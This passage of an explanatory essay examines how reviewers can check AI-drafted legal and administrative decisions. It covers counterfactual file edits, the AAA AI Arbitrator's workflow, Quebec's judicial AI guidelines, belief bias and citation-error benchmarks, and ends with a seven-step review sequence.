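Changing either fact alone has no effect, but changing both almost eliminates the refusals. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affected the decision. Courts risk a similar mistake when they excuse errors one by one.

Testing every combination of grounds soon becomes impractical, since ten grounds give 1,024 versions of the file. Removing all the stated grounds together is quicker. If the system still refuses, something else is producing the outcome. If it stops refusing, the reviewer can restore each ground by itself to find which are sufficient alone. This misses grounds that lead to a refusal only in combination, so the reviewer may also need to test some pairs.

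In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a two-by-two design to compare GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges in a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. The experiment could detect only the two influences they varied.

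### Altered files and missing models

If a reviewer removes the deposits, the file may still contain the applicant's explanation of them and the letter in which the authority asked about them. The system might then refuse because the file no longer makes sense. Reducing the deposits to 10 a week is a better edit. The dispute about the loan remains, but her income can't exceed 390 even if she loses that dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point that a medical explanation may be of little use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit.

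Altering the file can also lead the system to reason differently. If the deposits were smaller, the system might start to doubt the applicant's address and refuse for that reason instead. The outcome would be the same, but this would not show that the deposits played no part in the original decision, so the reviewer has to compare the reasons as well as the outcomes. Even irrelevant text can affect a model's answer. Harvard Law School describes an experiment by Carissa Chen in which telling models that red is the best colour influenced whether they classed a tomato as a vegetable.

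Some systems are no longer available to test by the time someone challenges a decision. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 before Nakamura could rerun the corrected audit, so the final version used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen warns that even the same commercial model may answer a question differently a few months later. Testing a successor doesn't show why the earlier model refused the claim.

An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the exact model version, instructions, settings and documents for each decision, and by getting the supplier to agree to continued access to the model. It could also run the tests on the day of the decision and store the results with the file. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, at one or two dollars, although a long case file would cost more.

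## What can a human reviewer catch, and in what order should the checks run?

A human reviewer of an AI-drafted decision usually has the draft, the case file and limited time, and often can't rerun the system. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator depends on such a reviewer in every case.

### What the arbitrator receives

The service opened on 3 November 2025, initially for two-party disputes only, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) adds that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the current procedure:

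1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The software summarises the whole case, with a timeline, and the parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
3. The software summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits them.
4. The software analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
5. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it.

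The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the draft cites the record, so the arbitrator can look up the evidence for a finding.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. They can correct a wrong date or a misreported argument in the summaries, but can't object to a step that first appears in the analysis. The losing party, who has the strongest reason to look for a bad step, sees the reasoning only when the award is final. Until then, the arbitrator is the only person who checks whether the conclusion follows.

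The arbitrator has three chances to intervene, which should help with a misidentified issue, like GPT-4.1's in the Polish exam, because the arbitrator can correct it before the software drafts an award based on it. But by the time the arbitrator sees the draft, they have already approved the list of issues and commented on the analysis, and may find it harder to notice something missing from both.

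### How often do arbitrators change the draft?

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) put the limit at $25,000 per claim and listed insurance disputes as the next planned area. By December 2026 the service also accepted commercial cases.

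The association's main page for the service advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. It gives no caseload and no figure for how often arbitrators change a draft. The association had published the same time saving in October 2025, before the service opened, based on early testing.

A published rate of changes would still be hard to interpret. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 5% of cases, perhaps 5% of the drafts were wrong and the arbitrators caught them all, or perhaps 20% were wrong and they caught a quarter.

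Courts may eventually have to consider how closely arbitrators read these drafts. Law360 (2025) expects challenges to the awards to focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the human exercised independent judgment. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell, without an obvious hallucination, that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Keeping the draft with the signed award would provide some evidence, but an arbitrator who studied a good draft and agreed with it would leave the same record as one who signed it unread.

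### Quebec: the judge reasons first

Quebec's courts want judges to do the reasoning themselves. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the province's courts signed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) attributes some of the urgency to a La Presse report in March about a judge's decision that cited non-existent case law.

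The guidelines are recommendations, and most of the restrictions are worded as advice. Judges should not use generative AI to analyse facts, assess evidence or write any of the reasoning in a decision. In stricter wording, they "must not" use it to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons.

Judges may consider using AI for secondary tasks, such as arranging events they have already identified into a chronology, if they check the result against the source. AI may help report what someone said, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. In the allowance case, AI could list the brother's payments, but a judge would have to decide whether they were income.

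In an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, judges confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, did not use its output as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier work. These precautions are meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

The guidelines also rule out some useful checks. Judges should not give a draft judgment to an AI tool, and the checklist advises against asking one to assess coherence. A judge who follows this advice cannot use a language model to look for a contradiction like the one between R1's dates and R5's finding about residence. The courts have good reason to keep drafts confidential, but a secure tool that only flagged possible contradictions would leave the decision with the judge. The courts plan to revise the guidelines periodically, including when secure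 tools become available.

Analysing the case first takes time, which the American service is supposed to save. An arbitrator could get much of the benefit with little effort by writing a line or two on each issue before opening the software's analysis. For the allowance claim, the notes might read "resident for 13 months" and "income 380, or 440 if the deposits count". The reviewer would then have recorded the gap in R4 before seeing that the claim had failed.

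Asking judges whether AI influenced them is a poor substitute for this. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 98-day trial in which 22 judges used nine AI assistants for tasks such as editing, translation and finding statutory provisions. The assistants were not allowed to draft judgments. None of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported that AI had influenced a decision, but people can be anchored without noticing.

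### Why readers accept bad steps

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard demonstrated it in 1983. They gave students short arguments and asked whether each conclusion necessarily followed from its premises. Some arguments were valid and some were not, and each kind had both believable and unbelievable conclusions. These are the percentages that the students accepted, averaged over three experiments:

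| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

One invalid argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Both premises could be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and then the conclusion would be false. Another argument had the same form but concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. Students were much better at rejecting invalid arguments when the conclusion was that absurd.

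A reviewer who suspects that applicants often hide income may therefore accept R4's figure of 440 without noticing the missing premise. Belief bias may also lead a reviewer who thinks a refusal is harsh to find fault with sound reasoning, since the students rejected 44% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they did not believe.

The participants were students judging very short arguments, so the percentages don't measure how often a lawyer would miss a bad step in a long decision. But fluent writing can mislead experts too, as it did at first with the examining committee in the Polish exam. Karp and colleagues had the same first impression, and describe GPT-4.1's text as nearly indistinguishable from a professional's. The evaluation separated logic and legal provisions from vocabulary, clarity and style, which makes it harder for good prose to make up for a bad step.

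A reviewer also can't rely on how confident the system seems. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 test cases on Indian contract law, including changes made by an amendment. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10, but its high-confidence error rate was 31.7%, often because it applied the old rules. The high-confidence error rates were 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2.

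Expert approval can also measure something other than correctness. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. The professors judged which answer was better for students, without a known correct answer as a reference. Their preference doesn't show whether they would have noticed a step that didn't follow.

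An operator can directly measure what reviewers catch by planting faults. Reviewers would read drafts based on closed cases, half of them with one bad step inserted, and the operator would randomly assign some reviewers a checklist or an AI tool. It should count both the bad steps that reviewers catch and the sound ones they reject. Some drafts should contain a planted fault that the tool misses, because reviewers may stop examining anything the tool has passed. The American Arbitration Association already trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analyses, so it could include this test in the training. The results would also help it interpret how often arbitrators change real drafts.

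### Seven checks on the allowance refusal

This table applies a full sequence of checks to the original allowance decision. The reviewer should try to keep the outcome covered until the sixth check, to reduce belief bias.

| Check | Who or what does it best | Result for the allowance refusal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the findings and rules | A language model, then a person who compares the list with the text | R6 contains both a fact (she did not answer) and an inference (her account is not credible) | Evidence that the decision never mentions |
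| 2. Check the premises against the record | Software for dates and amounts, a person for what a source means | The reviewer needs the tenancy papers, payslips, bank statements and letter | False documents, or evidence nobody collected |
| 3. Look for contradictions | A solver for dates and sums, a language model for statements in different words | R1 contradicts R5 | Statements that agree because they repeat the same mistake |
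| 4. Test each step using only the premises it cites | A solver for R4, a person for R6 | Neither step has enough support | A faulty translation, or a weakness in the evidence that nobody recognises |
| 5. Write out the missing premises | A language model to suggest them, a person who knows the rules to judge them | "The deposits are income" | An assumption that the model and the person share |
| 6. See whether the outcome survives the defects | A solver, or a person if the decision is short | The remaining reasons do not establish the refusal | Defects that the earlier checks missed |
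| 7. Rerun the system on altered files | The operator | Shows whether the deposits affected the outcome | An influence that nobody thought to vary |

#### Listing what the decision contains

A language model can quickly split a long decision into a list of separate statements, but a person has to check that the list keeps words such as "only if" and "the applicant says", because every later check relies on it.

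The reviewer should use the file to make a second list, of the points each party raised, and mark where the decision answers each one. This can reveal omissions that can't be seen from the decision alone. In the American procedure, the summaries that the parties have corrected provide most of this list. In the allowance case, the applicant's main point is that the deposits repay a loan, and only R6 answers it.

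#### Going to the record before arguing about logic

Checking the record first can settle a contradiction, as the tenancy papers could for R1 and R5.

An auditor who has to screen thousands of decisions might run these checks in reverse order. Software can look for contradictions using only the text, while a person may have to request and read each file. The auditor could start with the files of the flagged decisions and a random sample of the others, since a decision based on an invented judgment can still be consistent.

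Software can help to find invented authorities, but its flags need checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps to verify a citation, found 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct, with about 120 false alarms for every 84 errors found. Newer models may do better, but all five models tested struggled with the subtler types of error.

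A person should therefore open each authority that the outcome depends on, whether or not the software has flagged it, and read the relevant passage. They should check the evidence in the same way. The decision may correctly cite the bank statement to show 60 a week arriving from the brother, but the statement can't show whether he owed her money.

#### Testing a step away from its surroundings

Once the contradictions are resolved, the reviewer can test R4 by giving a colleague only the payslip figure, the deposits and the definition of income. A colleague who doesn't know that the decision refused the claim has less reason to favour 440. If the colleague answers "it depends why he pays her", the reviewer has found the missing premise.

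A reviewer working alone can keep the form of the argument and change its content until the conclusion is obviously wrong. Suppose the payslips show 380 and a shop sends the applicant a refund of 60. Nobody would conclude that her income that week was 440. The figures and the form of the argument are the same as in R4, so receiving money can't be enough to make it income. This method counters belief bias because the reviewer can no longer rely on a believable conclusion.

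A language model can run the same isolated test on hundreds of steps, although LLM judges have made many mistakes even on logic puzzles. For R6, a person still has to decide how much can be inferred about someone's honesty from an unanswered letter. The reviewer might ask whether the authority would disbelieve an applicant's account of a flooded kitchen because she had not answered a letter. If not, the decision needs to include a reason why silence matters more here.

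#### Asking the person who would dispute the premise

A language model can suggest premises missing from R4 and R6, and a lawyer can say whether any of them are law. But the losing party is often the best person to say whether a factual premise is disputed. The applicant would immediately object to "the deposits are income", and she may be the only person who knows that the letter went to an old address.

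The American procedure has a weakness here, because the parties do not see the stage where such premises are most likely to enter. An arbitrator who finds a decisive premise that neither side has addressed should, if the rules allow, put it to both sides before signing. This would take some of the time the service saves, but only when the outcome depends on the answer.

#### Deciding what to do with the defects

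The reviewer now uncovers the outcome and checks whether it follows without the doubtful statements. The refusal does not follow without R5, R6 and the assumption about the deposits. But the reviewer can't award the allowance either, because nobody has established what the deposits are.

So the reviewer next asks the brother and sister for evidence of the loan. Whatever they send becomes a new premise, which the reviewer must check against the record, compare with the other findings for conflicts, and test for what follows from it. For example, a bank record of a transfer to the brother would support her account of the loan, but the amount might be too small to explain all the payments.

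A long construction award may contain too many findings for one person to check this way. After noting provisional answers to the main issues, the arbitrator can uncover the total and work backwards through the figures and findings it depends on. Errors in findings that don't affect the award can wait. This saves effort only if the arbitrator traces the dependencies correctly, so it is worth having a program recalculate the total from the individual entries.

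#### Rerunning the system

The operator is usually best placed to run the last check, because it has the model, the settings and the original documents. An arbitrator or appellant who has only the text cannot run it, and may never learn that a caseworker's remark influenced the result.

Even operators may be unable to rerun the same system, because they may not control when the software changes. Midway through the Quebec trial, an update to Microsoft's platform changed how the AI assistants behaved, and the team had to retest everything before continuing.
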